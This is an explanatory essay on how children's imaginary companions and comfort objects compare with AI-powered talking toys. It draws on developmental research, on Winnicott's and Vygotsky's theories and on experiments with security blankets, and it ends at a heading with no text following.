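# Imaginary Friends and AI Companions: What Changes When a Child's Toy Answers Back

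## Imaginary friends, comfort objects and toys that talk

Young children often keep company with objects and imaginary characters. A two-year-old may refuse to go to bed without a particular blanket, and a four-year-old may explain at breakfast what an invisible dolphin did in the night. The child supplies both sides of any conversation with the blanket or the dolphin. Toy companies now sell soft toys that supply their own side of a spoken conversation using a language model, the type of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and other companies offer similar characters as apps.

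A comfort object is a blanket, soft toy or similar item that a young child depends on for comfort, typically at bedtime or away from home. Psychologists also call it a transitional object, a term from the British psychoanalyst Donald Winnicott that reflects his theory of its purpose. The object doesn't need a personality, since a child can take comfort in a blanket without imagining that it has thoughts.

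An imaginary companion is a character with its own personality that a child invents and treats as a friend over weeks or months. It may be an invisible friend or a personified object, which is a toy or other thing to which the child gives a lasting character and a voice. Taylor and Mottweiler (2008), in *Imaginary Companions*, describe an invisible friend called Nobby, a 160-year-old businessman who visited between trips to Portland and Seattle whenever the child needed to talk something over. Taylor, Cartwright and Carlson (1993), in *A Developmental Investigation of Children's Imaginary Companions*, give Hobbes, the stuffed tiger in the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes*, as an example of a personified object. The same teddy bear can be both a comfort object and a personified object in a single evening.

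Playing with either sort of companion is a form of pretend play, in which a person knowingly treats one situation as if it were another, as when a child uses a banana as a phone. According to Lillard and Sobel (1998), in *The Influence of Fantasy on Children's Understanding of Pretense*, children pretend from as early as 18 months and seem to follow other people's pretending by 28 months. By then they understand that if someone pretends to spill tea, the place where it landed is "wet".

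Theory of mind is the ability to understand that others have beliefs, wishes and feelings that differ from one's own. A girl shows it when she predicts that her brother will look for his chocolate in the drawer where he left it, even though she saw their mother move it to the fridge. Some studies link having an imaginary companion with better performance on such tasks, which is one reason psychologists take these companions seriously.

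Anthropomorphism means attributing human thoughts, feelings or intentions to something that is not human. It overlaps with pretending, but children can pretend that a bear is hungry without believing it. When they anthropomorphise a machine, they may believe it really has these human qualities. In *Young children's anthropomorphism of an AI chatbot* (2025), a small study of 23 parent-child pairs, children rated their parent's mental abilities above the chatbot's overall, but still rated the chatbot's ability to perceive and to know things above 4 out of 5.

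A parasocial relationship is a one-sided emotional bond with a character or figure who does not know the person, such as a child's love for a television presenter. The term only partly fits a talking toy, because the toy answers and may use the child's name.

### What counts as an imaginary friend

Most researchers start from a definition of imaginary friends that Margaret Svendsen published in 1934. It describes an invisible character that the child names and mentions to other people, or plays with directly, for at least several months, and that has "an air of reality for the child, but no apparent objective basis". Svendsen excluded play in which the child personifies an object or takes on a role, so her definition covers Nobby but not Hobbes. *When my mummy and daddy aren't looking at me* (Davis, King and colleagues, 2022) reprints the definition, including this exclusion.

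Later researchers counted toys like Hobbes as imaginary friends. Adams, Stanford and Singh (2022), in *Reconceptualizing Imaginary Friends*, trace the argument to the psychologist Paul Harris, who thought it unnecessary to exclude toys because children do the same thing with them as with invisible friends, acting out someone else's part in words and gestures. Davis, Fernyhough and colleagues (2026), in *A cross-national study examining imaginary companions and face pareidolia*, give the usual reason, which is similar, that both kinds of companion seem to serve similar cognitive functions for the child.

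Adams and colleagues side with Svendsen against grouping personified toys with invisible friends, partly because play with a toy is plainly pretence, while some cultures do not regard a child's unseen visitor as imaginary. They cite a researcher who went to India to study imaginary friends. Adults there told her that children were never alone enough to need one, but that children did speak to invisible companions, who the adults said came from a spirit world or a past life. Children also treat the two differently. *Children's play with their imaginary companions* (Majors and Baines, 2017) cites a study of 78 preschoolers who tended to treat invisible friends as equals and to look after their personified toys.

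Nearly every child has a stuffed animal, so researchers who count toys as imaginary friends look for evidence that the child imagines the toy has a mind. In the best-known American study, a doll or stuffed animal counted only if the child added some psychological detail, such as "She is nice to me", according to the University of Washington's *Imaginary friends most kids have one or more* (2004).

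### Why the counts disagree

Published figures for the share of children with an imaginary companion range from 5% in a Nepalese sample to 72% in *Imagining Others' Minds*. Some of that range may reflect real differences between children, but much of it comes from differences in what studies count as an imaginary companion.

The share of children with imaginary companions can differ by tens of percentage points depending on whether toys count. Taylor and Mottweiler report that about 65% of children up to the age of seven have had a companion if toys are included, and 37% if only invisible friends are. In *Imagining Others' Minds*, the 72% consists of 51% whose companion was a toy and 21% whose companion was invisible, so the same sample could be reported as showing that "most children" or "one child in five" had an imaginary companion.

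The choice of definition also changes comparisons between countries. Davis and colleagues asked 185 Chinese and 106 British adults about their childhoods. Invisible friends were reported by 30% of the British adults and 8% of the Chinese adults. When personified objects were included, the totals were 56% and 40%. These are adults' memories, from volunteers recruited largely online, so the narrowing of the gap is more trustworthy than the percentages themselves. Moriguchi and Todo (2018), in *Prevalence of Imaginary Companions in Children*, found a similar pattern in a meta-analysis of studies of children under 12. Children in Western cultures were more likely than Japanese children to report invisible friends, but the total including personified objects did not differ across cultures.

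Estimates also depend on the period the question covers. The 65% is a lifetime figure from *The characteristics and correlates of fantasy in school-age children* (2004), by Marjorie Taylor, Stephanie Carlson and colleagues, who interviewed 152 children aged three and four and saw 100 of them again three years later. According to the University of Washington, 28% of the preschoolers and 31% of the school-age children had a companion when they were interviewed. Companions come and go (one child in the study described 13), so a count on any given day misses many of them, while a lifetime count depends on memory. A British survey of nearly 1,800 children aged 5 to 12, which Majors and Baines summarise, found that 46% had or had once had a companion, and that 43% of six-year-olds and 19% of ten-year-olds had a current one.

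It is less clear how much prevalence depends on whom the researcher asks. Parents miss some companions. In the American study, 27% of the children described a friend their parents did not know about, and in the much smaller study by Taylor and colleagues, the parents of three of the twelve children with companions had said there was none. Yet Yamaguchi and Moriguchi (2022), in *Did Children Interact With Their Personified Objects During the COVID-19 Pandemic?*, cite a meta-analysis in which prevalence was the same whether caregivers or children reported. Both findings can hold if the errors roughly cancel, as children also leave companions out. The youngest of the twelve denied having a pretend friend until the researcher asked about "Bla-Bla" by name.

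Yamaguchi and Moriguchi's results suggest that parents' reports of personified objects depend on how much play the parents see. The researchers surveyed 560 Japanese caregivers before the pandemic and a different 560 during the spring 2020 state of emergency. The odds that a caregiver reported a personified object doubled, but the number of newly created ones rose only from 19 to 21. Children may have gone back to old toys or, as the researchers also suggest, parents stuck at home may have noticed more.

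Studies combine these choices in different ways. *My Neighbor* counts a companion if either the child or the mother reports one, now or in the past. *Goal Attribution toward Non-Human Objects during Infancy Predicts Imaginary Companion Status* relies on parents alone and requires a companion with a name that stayed the same over time and lasted more than a month. The first rule would probably yield a higher count than the second among the same children. An average percentage across such studies depends on the mix of rules as much as on the children, so a figure is useful only when quoted with its rule.

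### How a toy comes to answer

One of the Chinese adults surveyed by Davis and colleagues remembered a rabbit doll that always listened. This person complained that "it can't respond to me".

Toymakers have long tried to address that complaint. Thomas Edison's company sold a doll with a small phonograph inside in 1890, and around 1960 Mattel's Chatty Cathy spoke one of a handful of recorded phrases when a child pulled a string. Neither doll responded to what the child said. Sony's robot dog AIBO, which went on sale in 1999, reacted to people but did not converse. Mattel's Hello Barbie, introduced in 2015, answered what the child said. *AI teddy bears should not give bondage advice* (Domb, 2025) describes how the child held down the doll's belt buckle and spoke, and the doll sent the recording over wi-fi to a server, which compared it with a script and sent back the most relevant line. *If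 My Toy Could Talk* (Xiao, Rajapaksha and colleagues, 2026) reports that the script held more than 8,000 recorded lines.

An AI toy, in the sense of a physical toy that holds open-ended spoken conversation by means of a language model, begins in the same way and then does something different. Suppose a child asks a plush rocket why the moon is following the car. Designs vary, but a typical sequence runs like this:

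1. A microphone in the toy records the question, and the toy sends the recording to a server.
2. Speech-recognition software turns the recording into text. If it mishears "moon" as "moo", every later step works from "moo".
3. The company's software joins that text to the conversation so far and to the persona instructions, in which the developer has set out the character, manner and rules of the toy: a cheerful rocket, say, that uses short sentences and never discusses weapons.
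4. The language model takes in the whole bundle and generates a reply piece by piece, each time computing which words are likely to come next. It does not look up a stored answer, and the same question may get a different reply tomorrow.
5. A filter checks the child's words, the draft reply or both for forbidden subjects, and may substitute a stock sentence.
6. Speech-synthesis software reads the reply aloud in the toy's voice.

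Many products add a memory that stores facts from the conversation, such as the name of the child's dog. The software includes these facts in the bundle at step 3 on later days; otherwise, the model would start each new session without any information about the child. Parents usually also get an app that connects the toy to the home network and, depending on the product, lets them set limits or read what the child and the toy said.

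Xiao and colleagues built ToyTalk, a system that lets children help define a toy's persona. They gave it to 76 children aged seven to nine, each of whom photographed a familiar toy and answered questions such as "What is your toy's job or special purpose?" The system added the answers to a character specification, which the model used along with the conversation to compose each reply. The children could also adjust the voice and its pitch. Persona instructions influence what the character says but don't fully determine it. Xiao and colleagues point out that the model may add traits that nobody specified or lose ones that the child expected to last.

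This is the main difference from Hello Barbie. *Toys that listen, talk, and play* (2026) describes a shift from constrained, task-specific AI to open-ended conversation. An employee could have read all 8,000 of Hello Barbie's lines before the doll went on sale. Nobody can read everything a language model might say, so a toy maker has to rely on instructions, filters and testing. But the toy can say something relevant about a moon, a dead hamster or a game the child made up a minute ago, which a script of 8,000 lines could not reliably do.

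Sales figures for AI toys are uncertain. Spichak (2026), in *Policymakers and Researchers Zero In On the Impact of AI Toys*, gives an unsourced estimate of 22 million AI-integrated toys sold worldwide in 2025, 10 million of them for educational purposes. Domb, also without a source, puts the number of AI toy companies in China at more than 1,500 and the expected market for 2025 at over £3 billion. Domb also counts a furry creature that reacts to voices and cuddles as an AI toy. The number of toys that actually converse is probably well below 22 million, but it is hard to say by how much.

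### Tea with two bears

A four-year-old girl sits a silent toy bear at a table and holds an empty cup to its mouth. She decides that the bear says the tea is too hot, so she blows on the cup. Then the bear drinks, or it is in a bad mood and throws the cup on the floor. Imaginary friends are often just as difficult. One child complained to Taylor and Mottweiler that hers "hits me on the head and puts yogurt in my hair", though she had invented this behaviour herself. In this kind of play the child has sole authorship, meaning that she alone decides what the companion says, wants and does. To keep the tea party going, the girl has to work out what a bear might want.

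Suppose the bear has a microphone and a language model, and she offers it tea. If the bear thanks her and asks for honey, she has to find some, which was not in her plan and may well improve the game. The bear might instead explain that tea comes from a plant and offer to teach her more. Its speech recognition could turn "tea" into "three", so that it starts to count. Or it might tell her that it is a toy and cannot drink. Spichak reports a similar case from a University of Cambridge study, in which a child told an AI toy called Gabbo that it was time to go to sleep, and the toy answered that it did not sleep.

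Whichever it is, she now has a line in her game that she did not write, and she has to go along with it, argue, ignore it or try again. Xiao and colleagues found that when a reply did not fit, the seven- to nine-year-olds who used ToyTalk mostly corrected the toy, persisted or tested it again. Few went back to the settings to change the character. ToyTalk gave them that option, but most AI toys come with a character the maker has already chosen. What changes for a child when a company supplies the bear's half of the conversation, and what should the company have the bear say, refuse to say, or leave for her to make up?

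## Theories of what a silent object does for a child

Understanding what changes when a toy bear answers requires a theory of what a silent one does for a child. The two most influential theories, by Donald Winnicott and the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky, are older than any toy that could hold a conversation. Applying them to AI toys therefore requires inferences that are less certain than the theories themselves.

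### Found or invented

In *Transitional Objects and Transitional Phenomena*, Winnicott (1953) observed that many babies between four and twelve months old pick out a corner of a blanket, a bundle of wool or even a tune, and come to need it at bedtime. He called such things transitional because he placed them between two stages. A newborn, in his view, experiences the mother's breast as part of itself, something that appears because the baby wants it. An older child knows that other people and things exist separately. The blanket is the baby's first "not-me" possession, but the baby doesn't yet treat it as fully part of the outside world.

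Winnicott's typical case is a boy he calls Y, who at five or six months adopted the end of a blanket and tickled his nose with the wool sticking out of it. Y later named it "Baa". When someone gave it to him, he sucked it and stopped being anxious, and if bedtime was near he fell asleep within minutes. Y's older brother had a toy rabbit, but Winnicott doesn't count it as a transitional object because it never mattered more to the boy than his mother did. Many ordinary comfort objects would presumably fail that test too.

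Winnicott lists seven qualities of the baby's relationship with the object:

1. The baby claims rights over it and the adults go along with this, although the baby's control is already less than total.
2. The baby cuddles it, and also loves it roughly and damages it.
3. It must not change unless the baby changes it.
4. It has to survive the baby's love, hatred and plain aggression.
5. It must seem to have some life or reality of its own, for instance through warmth, movement or texture.
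6. Adults see it as coming from outside the baby. For the baby it comes neither from outside nor from within, and it isn't a hallucination.
7. Over the years it gradually loses its meaning. The child neither forgets it nor mourns it, and it ends up "relegated to limbo".

The third quality explains why a mother may leave a blanket dirty and smelly. Washing it interrupts the baby's experience and can destroy the blanket's value. Because of the sixth, adults follow an unspoken rule not to ask the baby whether he made the object up or found it. Winnicott thought that keeping inner and outer reality apart is a strain at every age, and that the object provides a rest from it. The object loses its meaning because the same kind of experience spreads into play, and later into art and religion.

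Nothing on Winnicott's list rules out speech, and a voice meets the fifth requirement, that the object show some sign of life. Constancy is more of a problem, because an AI toy's replies vary from day to day and its maker can alter the persona overnight. On Winnicott's account, altering the persona resembles washing a child's blanket, except that the parents may not know about it. A toy that greets the child by name and asks to play again might also take longer to lose its importance than a blanket, which does nothing to hold the child's attention. If the company switches off its servers before then, the toy stops working and the child may well mourn it.

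Winnicott held that adults should not ask a baby whether they created a comfort object or found it. This is probably not a good argument against telling children what an AI toy is. A toy that says it is a computer does answer Winnicott's question, but his rule protects infants, and he also gave parents the task of gradually "disillusioning" the child. A four-year-old who is given an AI toy is already well into that process.

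Another passage in the paper is about a mother's care, but it reads like a warning about agreeable chatbots. Winnicott writes that a good enough mother adapts almost completely to her baby at first and then less and less, as the baby becomes able to bear it. The frustration helps make other people and things real to the child. If the close adaptation goes on too long, an object that behaves perfectly becomes "no better than an hallucination". A blanket never adapts to anyone, but a toy that answers is somewhat more like the mother. Under Winnicott's theory, it would then need to accommodate the child less as the child grows, which a fixed instruction to be cheerful and agreeable would not achieve.

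The paper's evidence is thin by modern standards. It consists of the two brothers, a chart of seven children in one family, and a conversation with an eleven-year-old about a purple rabbit that "still visits me". Winnicott says he held back other cases to avoid suggesting they were rare. His description of what babies do with blankets is easy to recognise, but nothing in the paper favours his explanation over a simpler one, such as that familiar soft things calm babies down.

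### An object that does not hit back

*The Use of an Object* (Winnicott, 1969) develops the fourth quality, survival, much further. It distinguishes relating to an object from using it. A person can relate to something that consists largely of his own projections, the feelings and ideas he has put there himself. To use an object, he has to accept that it exists independently of him. Winnicott illustrates this with two babies at the breast, one feeding on itself and the other on milk from a woman.

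A child moves from relating to an object to using it by attacking it, at least in fantasy, and finding that it is still there. An object that survives the child's wish to destroy it must be outside the child's control, and the child can now love it as a real thing. Winnicott specifies that to survive means to "not retaliate". A mother may fail at this by reacting moralistically when her baby bites, and a psychoanalyst by using an interpretation to deflect a patient's attack. Winnicott thought it was worse for a patient if the analyst became retaliatory than if the analyst died.

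A teddy bear's expression doesn't change when a child throws it downstairs. If she shouts "I hate you" at an AI toy, it might say that it feels sad, explain that friends use kind words, or end the session. Under Winnicott's theory, all of these would probably count as retaliation, though many parents would prefer the explanation about kind words. A calm, friendly reply seems better, but in his account the object's survival impresses the child because it could have been destroyed. If the toy replies blandly whatever she says, she may come to feel that nothing she does has any effect. A silent bear avoids this problem because she decides how badly she has hurt it.

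Winnicott says that the idea came from his clinical experience. He develops it largely from the analysis of severely disturbed patients, reasoning back from them to babies. No one can observe the unconscious destruction on which he bases his theory, but researchers can test part of the theory by observing what a child does after a toy protests.

### The stick that becomes a horse

*Play and its role in the mental development of the child* (Vygotsky, 1966), a lecture from 1933, is about children from three to six. Vygotsky argues that play begins when a child has wishes that can't be satisfied at once and don't go away. For example, a boy who wants to ride a horse but doesn't have one rides a stick instead.

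The stick also helps him think. According to Vygotsky, a very young child can't separate what words mean from what he sees. When asked to repeat "Tanya is walking" while Tanya sits in front of him, a two-year-old says that Tanya is sitting down. Objects largely determine what such a child does, so seeing a bell is enough to make him ring it. In play, things lose this "motivating force", and the boy who sees a stick can act on the idea of a horse.

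In Vygotsky's account, a young child who pretends a stick is a horse can't yet hold on to the idea of a horse unaided. He needs a physical object, which Vygotsky calls a pivot, to detach the meaning "horse" from real horses. Vygotsky writes ordinary perception as the fraction object/meaning, in which the object dominates, and play as the inverse, meaning/object. At school age the child can do without the stick, and play turns into inner speech and abstract thought.

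Not every object can serve as a pivot. Vygotsky says that any stick can be a horse but a postcard can't, presumably because a child can't ride a postcard. A soft bear is a good pivot because it can be a patient, a baby or a burglar. An AI toy comes with a meaning already attached. If it keeps saying that it is a rocket, a child will find it harder to use as a baby, and its questions prompt the child to answer, much as a bell prompts a child to ring it. Vygotsky's theory therefore predicts that children will give a talking toy fewer roles than a silent one, and that more of what they do will follow from what the toy last said.

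Vygotsky illustrates the role of rules in play with two sisters, aged five and seven, who decided to play at being sisters. They dressed alike and walked about holding hands because the game required them to behave as sisters do. Children make such rules themselves, unlike rules such as not touching other people's things. A toy that refuses to discuss weapons brings an adult's rule into a game of pirates. But Vygotsky does not require a child to make the rules alone, since the sisters made theirs together and he also describes children playing with their mothers. A language model can also take direction, for example by coughing when a child tells it that it is now a sick baby. If it does so reliably, it may be quite a good pivot, Vygotsky's term for an object that a child uses to stand for something else.

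Vygotsky thought imaginary situations were impossible for children under three. That age looks too late, since Lillard and Sobel put the first pretending at 18 months. He may have meant sustained games with roles and rules, which do come later than simple pretending, such as sipping from an empty cup.

### Working out what the bear would say

Paul Harris, who argued for counting personified toys as imaginary companions, explains this kind of play as simulation. The child uses her own mind as a model of another's, imagining that she has the other's wishes and beliefs and working out what she would then feel or do. A girl who decides that her bear finds the tea too hot sets aside her own liking for tea and reacts from the bear's point of view. Marjorie Taylor's descriptions of long-lasting friends such as Nobby the businessman suggest how much of this a child may do. Over months, the child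 has to keep track of what Nobby knows and likes and keep it separate from her own knowledge and tastes.

If imagining a toy bear's reactions is practice, it should improve a child's theory of mind, although children whose theory of mind is already good may simply invent more friends. A bear that talks back would seem to give the child less practice, because it supplies the reactions the child would otherwise imagine.

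An AI toy that supplies its own lines may not reduce a child's practice at theory of mind. Playmates supply their own lines too, and nobody thinks they are bad for theory of mind. Working out why someone said something is also practice. The overall effect depends on what the child would otherwise be doing and on whether the toy's replies have reasons the child can work out. A playmate who refuses pretend tea has a reason, but a toy may refuse it because of a misheard word, a filter, or a character trait that disappears ten minutes later. A child who explains such replies by what the toy wants is learning about minds from a poor example.

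Constantinescu, Uszkai and colleagues (2022) are more optimistic in *Children-Robot Friendship, Moral Agency, and Aristotelian Virtue Development*. They argue that companion robots, which they call "personified robotic objects", can support moral development as imaginary companions do, by giving children chances to exercise affection, moral imagination and reasoning. Their conditions are that the robot shouldn't return affection as if it were a true friend, and that the design should use kits that involve children in making it. Helping to make the robot restores some of the authorship that children lose with a finished product.

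Some worry that a robot that doesn't object to abuse lets children practise cruelty. Winnicott, however, regarded rough treatment of an object that doesn't protest as part of healthy development. The two positions may apply to different ages, since a seven-year-old who enjoys making a toy beg might be cruel in a way that a baby biting a blanket is not.

### Projection, engagement and friction

Sherry Turkle of MIT has made the most direct comparison between Winnicott's objects and toys that respond. She had long described computers as Rorschach blots, onto which people project their own concerns. In Edge's *What Is Today's Most Important Unreported Story?* (2000), she wrote that this metaphor no longer suited digital pets and dolls, because they "demand engagement". In *Diary* (2006), she explains that a teddy bear could serve as a transitional object because it did nothing, which left the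 child to give it meaning. With a digital doll, she writes, "projection gives way to engagement". When the doll says "Hug me!", the idea of a hug comes from the doll rather than the child.

Turkle's evidence is mostly what children said to her. A five-year-old thought her Furby, an owl-like robot that appeared to learn English, was alive "because it might want to hug me". A nine-year-old decided it was "a Furby kind of alive, not an animal kind of alive". Children had judged earlier electronic toys alive if the toys seemed to think. With Furbies and with Tamagotchis, virtual pets that died if neglected, they talked instead about how attached they were to the toy and how it might feel about them. She concluded that asking someone to look after a machine is a powerful way to create attachment.

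The Furby remarks don't quite support the claim that children project less onto toys that talk. The five-year-old said only that her Furby *might* want to hug her, which sounds like projection with some encouragement from the toy. Turkle also doesn't report what the same children said about their silent toys. Her claim is more useful as a prediction, which could be tested by counting the wishes a child attributes to a toy that the toy never expressed. If Turkle is right, children should attribute fewer such wishes to toys that talk.

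Dana Suskind, a professor of surgery and paediatrics at the University of Chicago, is mainly concerned with the people an AI companion might replace. Michigan Public's *The Trojan Teddy Bear* (2026) sets out the argument of her book *Human Raised*. Young children learn best from social partners, and AI can engage that readiness to learn in a way that television couldn't. Relationships with people also involve misunderstandings, frustration, quarrels and making up, and Suskind thinks this "productive struggle" is how children learn resilience and control of their emotions. An AI companion, by contrast, can be endlessly patient and affirming, and she compares it to fruit snacks, which make real fruit seem not sweet enough.

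*What we still don't know about AI and children's relationships* (Shah and Murphy-Reuter, 2026) makes the same argument in terms of needs. A conversational agent can disagree with a child, but it never needs comforting and has no hurt feelings for the child to notice.

Suskind doesn't warn parents about silent teddy bears, though they have no needs either, so the absence of needs can't be the whole problem. For her argument to hold, talking toys must either replace time with people, which silent toys mostly don't do, or teach children to expect people to be as accommodating as the toys. Both are plausible, but neither has direct evidence. Shah and Murphy-Reuter describe a review of more than 30 policy documents and reports in which about 5% of the research looked at AI's effects on relationships and attachment.

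AI toys also create friction when they mishear children or refuse requests. One of the two authors watched children aged five and six play with an AI toy they had named Gremmy. When its battery ran low, it told the five-year-old to find a charger, and he began searching the house. This resembles a need, and Turkle's account suggests that it would strengthen his attachment. But it isn't the kind of need Suskind has in mind, because the boy had nobody to negotiate with or make up with afterwards. A company could add more friction by making the toy sulk, but in Winnicott's theory, sulking is retaliation. Suskind's argument also offers little support for it, because the child would have no one to repair a relationship with.

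### Talking to a machine as make-believe

This worry is weaker if children are only pretending that the toy is someone. Turkle herself once thought that people talked to ELIZA, an early program that imitated a psychotherapist, in a spirit of "as if". She came to doubt this of later machines. Other researchers think people are pretending with robots and chatbots in general.

Clark and Fischer (2023), in *Social robots as depictions of social agents*, argue that people understand a social robot much as they understand a puppet. Kermit the Frog is a piece of cloth, a puppet made to look like a frog, and a talking frog named Kermit. A viewer can attend to any of these and rarely confuses them. A robot can similarly be seen as machinery, as a depiction, and as the character it depicts.

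Clark and Fischer's main example is a robot that brought water to three Danish adults and said "Cheers!" in English. One woman raised her glass and said "Cheers" back. She then talked to her friends in Danish in front of the robot, which would have been very rude to a waiter. Clark and Fischer argue that she had shifted her attention from the character to the machine. Their model also allows people to feel real emotion without false belief, as when they cry at films about characters they know are invented.

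Philosophers have made similar proposals about chatbots, called fictionalism. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, holds that a chatbot's outputs are literally meaningless but fictionally meaningful. He classes the exchange as prop-oriented make-believe, which is pretence used to learn about something real, as when someone locates a town on the heel of the Italian "boot". A user can therefore learn true things from a character that doesn't mean anything by what it says.

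The University of Exeter's *“Fictional” chatbots help explain popularity of artificial intelligence* summarises a study by the philosopher Tom Roberts, which treats chatbots as fictional characters that converse and have no author in the traditional sense. This would explain why people rarely worry that a chatbot is lonely while it is off and have few qualms about wiping its memory. People can take part in this pretence by acting as if someone were there, without deciding to imagine it.

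If children also see it this way, a conversation with an AI bear is make-believe, like a tea party, except that the AI supplies part of the story. The conversation could still be harmful. Roberts warns that a likeable character may persuade people of false things about the real world. Friend and Goffin's *Chatbot-fictionalism and empathetic AI* examines make-believe accounts alongside the concern that users may become emotionally dependent or open to exploitation. People can get hooked on fiction even when they know it is fiction.

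### Whether a three-year-old is pretending

Clark and Fischer assume that people know a robot is an artefact, which is a safe assumption about Danish adults. A three-year-old would have to know that the bear is a manufactured thing, imagine a character, and keep the two apart. On the full version of the theory, she would also have to interpret the character partly by what its makers intended, which would be difficult for a child that age.

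*On depicting social agents* (Clark and Fischer, 2023) answers critics who thought depictions too complicated for people to use easily. It points out that children begin to use performed depictions, such as acting something out with a gesture, at around 18 months. Together with the evidence on early pretending, this makes it likely that a three-year-old can treat a talking bear as make-believe, but it doesn't establish that she does. When she speaks for a silent bear, she knows where the words come from because she chose them. She doesn't know where an AI bear's words come from, and a true explanation involving servers and predicted text would mean little to her.

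An article in The Conversation about a responsive doll says that children can tell real from unreal at about age three, with "moments of confusion", and suggests that a doll that responds may cause such moments. MIT Media Lab's *Should children form emotional bonds with robots* reports that three- and four-year-olds weren't sure whether robots were smarter than they were, while children aged six to ten believed that robots were smarter. People don't usually wonder whether a puppet is smarter than they are, or believe that it is.

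Several of Clark and Fischer's critics rely on research with children. Girouard-Hallam and Danovitch (2023), in *Children's interactions with virtual assistants*, suggest that children used to voice assistants may see robots as a new kind of social agent. *Social robots as social learning partners* (2023) argues that children treat robots as important sources of information rather than as interactive toys. This suggests that children don't treat everything a robot says as pretend, but it doesn't refute the make-believe view, since children also learn facts from television puppets.

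Experience with pretending may not protect children either. Clark and Fischer cite evidence that children who do more role play are more willing to attribute human qualities to robots. This evidence is hard to interpret, because a child who says that a robot has feelings may be pretending.

The make-believe view probably explains only some of what a three-year-old does with a talking bear, possibly even within one conversation. She may know that the tea is pretend but believe that the bear remembers her dog's name, which is true in a sense if the software has stored it. Everything a silent bear "knows" is pretend, but an AI bear says both pretend and true things in the same voice, and the child has to sort them out.

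A researcher could look for the boundary between pretending and believing by having a toy bear say that it is hungry. A child who offers an imaginary biscuit is playing, but one who fetches a real biscuit may be playing or worried. The researcher would therefore wait until the game was over and ask the child whether the bear gets hungry in the cupboard.

### What each theory predicts

Winnicott comes closest of these writers to a theory of privacy, though none of them offers one. He wanted adults to leave the child's relationship with the object unchallenged, and the eleven-year-old with the purple rabbit was very shy about it. A toy that sends recordings to a company, or transcripts to a parent's phone, lets other people hear or read what the child says to it, which a silent object does not.

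| Function | With a silent object | Predicted change if it answers | A possible test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | Familiar feel and smell help the child settle | Winnicott: little gain from speech if texture and routine stay the same. Turkle: stronger attachment if the toy asks for care | Time to settle with the same toy switched on and off |
| Authorship | The child invents every reply | Simulation account: less composing of another's reactions, more interpreting. Turkle: fewer wishes added by the child. Mallory and Roberts: make-believe continues with a partner | Count the lines and wishes the child invents for the toy |
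| Control | The child sets the toy's role and the rules | Vygotsky: the toy's fixed identity and questions steer the game, unless it accepts new roles | Count the roles the toy plays and who starts each new event |
| Constancy | Only the child changes it | Winnicott: a new voice or manner breaks continuity and may destroy the toy's value | Change the voice and see whether the child still wants the toy |
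| Surviving anger | It is the same after an attack | Winnicott: a hurt or moralising reply is retaliation. Suskind: no real feelings, so no practice in repair | Compare play after a hurt reply and after an even one |
| Privacy | Nobody else hears | Winnicott, by extension: the child holds back or gives up the toy as a confidant | Compare what children tell it before and after learning who can listen |
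| Fading away | It loses meaning slowly and the child doesn't mourn | Winnicott, by extension: later fading if it invites the child back, or an abrupt loss if the service ends | Follow children for years and record how use ends |

Researchers could test the predictions about authorship, control and anger in a playroom within weeks, ideally using silent and speaking versions of an otherwise identical toy. The long-term predictions are much harder to test. Families who buy AI toys differ from families who don't, so a simple comparison of their children at age ten would partly reflect those differences. This problem is most severe for Suskind's claim about friction, because it concerns the effect of many small experiences over years.

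Failed predictions would also weaken some theories more than others. If children gave a talking bear as many roles as a silent one, Vygotsky's account of the pivot would need at least some revision. If they kept playing happily after a toy scolded them, a follower of Winnicott could still say that the damage was unconscious. Winnicott's claim about constancy is easier to test, because an experimenter can offer a child an exact copy of her blanket and see whether she accepts it.

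## Experiments with blankets, copied toys and dolls

The comfort a blanket gives is the easiest part of Winnicott's theory to test. An experimenter can take children to an unfamiliar place, let some of them keep their blankets, and watch what they do. The American psychologists Passman and Weisberg did this in 1975. In later decades, other researchers tried to copy children's favourite toys and sent children home with dolls. None of these objects could answer, so the results provide a baseline for judging toys that can.

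### A blanket in a strange room

Passman and Weisberg left young children in an unfamiliar playroom with their mother, their blanket, a favourite hard toy, or nothing familiar. Richard Passman reports in his encyclopedia entry *Security Objects* that the children with their mother or blanket played and explored more, and cried less, than the others. The blanket worked as well as the mother, but only for children who were attached to it. Unattached children with their blanket settled relatively badly and were more upset.

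Softness and familiarity alone can't explain this, since the blankets of children who weren't attached to them were presumably soft and familiar too. But a blanket that is always there when a mother feeds or soothes her child could become comforting by association, as social learning theory would predict, so the result doesn't show that Winnicott was right about the reason.

Pacifiers seem to work differently from blankets, which soothe a child only once the child has become attached to them. Halonen and Passman (1978), in *Pacifiers' Effects upon Play and Separations from the Mother for the One-Year-Old*, observed 48 one-year-olds in a playroom with their mother, a pacifier or no familiar object. The pacifier generally encouraged play whether or not the mother had rated her baby as attached to it, perhaps because sucking soothes almost any baby.

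Many children never form such an attachment. Passman describes a survey of almost 700 American mothers in which 60% of 18-month-olds were at least mildly attached to a blanket. The figure was 57% at 39 months and 16% at 63 months. Passman also cites figures of 18% for Korean children and 5% for children in rural Italy.

Researchers can assign blankets at random but not attachment to them, so the attached children may have differed from the others in ways nobody measured. *Relations between children's attachments to their mothers and to security blankets* (2004) found that toddlers' attachment to a blanket was unrelated to how securely they were attached to their mothers, contrary to a common suspicion that blanket-attached children are insecure. Researchers left the 67 toddlers in a new playroom with a stranger and their blanket. Those who stayed longest were attached to their blanket and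 "avoidant" towards their mother, meaning roughly that they tended not to go to her for comfort. They may have relied on the blanket instead. If talking toys work the same way, they could be most helpful to children who seldom turn to their parents for comfort.

The most practical experiment took place during medical check-ups. Ybarra, Passman and Eisenberg (2000), in *The Presence of Security Blankets or Mothers (or Both) Affects Distress*, randomly assigned 64 three-year-olds, some of whom were attached to a blanket, to go through four routine procedures with their mother, their blanket, both or neither. The researchers recorded the children's behaviour and physiological measures, including heart rate and blood pressure. For blanket-attached children, the blanket reduced distress as much as the mother did, and having both was no better than having one. But with only 64 children divided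 by condition and blanket attachment, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference between mother and blanket. Passman adds that a blanket can be less effective than a mother in especially frightening situations.

*Preferences for Mothers and Security Blankets and Their Effectiveness as Reinforcers* (Passman and Adams, 1982) reports three studies with 100 preschool-aged children. The children chose their mother over the blanket and worked harder to see her. A glimpse of the blanket was also an effective reward for children attached to it. Passman concludes that seeing a blanket can soothe a child who isn't touching it.

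In the third of those studies, children would reliably keep responding to hear their mother's voice or see her on a television screen, but not to hear or see an unfamiliar woman. An AI toy's voice is also unfamiliar at first, so the experiment gives no reason to expect speech to help on the first night. A child might come to find that voice comforting after months of bedtimes, as she does with a blanket.

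### The copying machine

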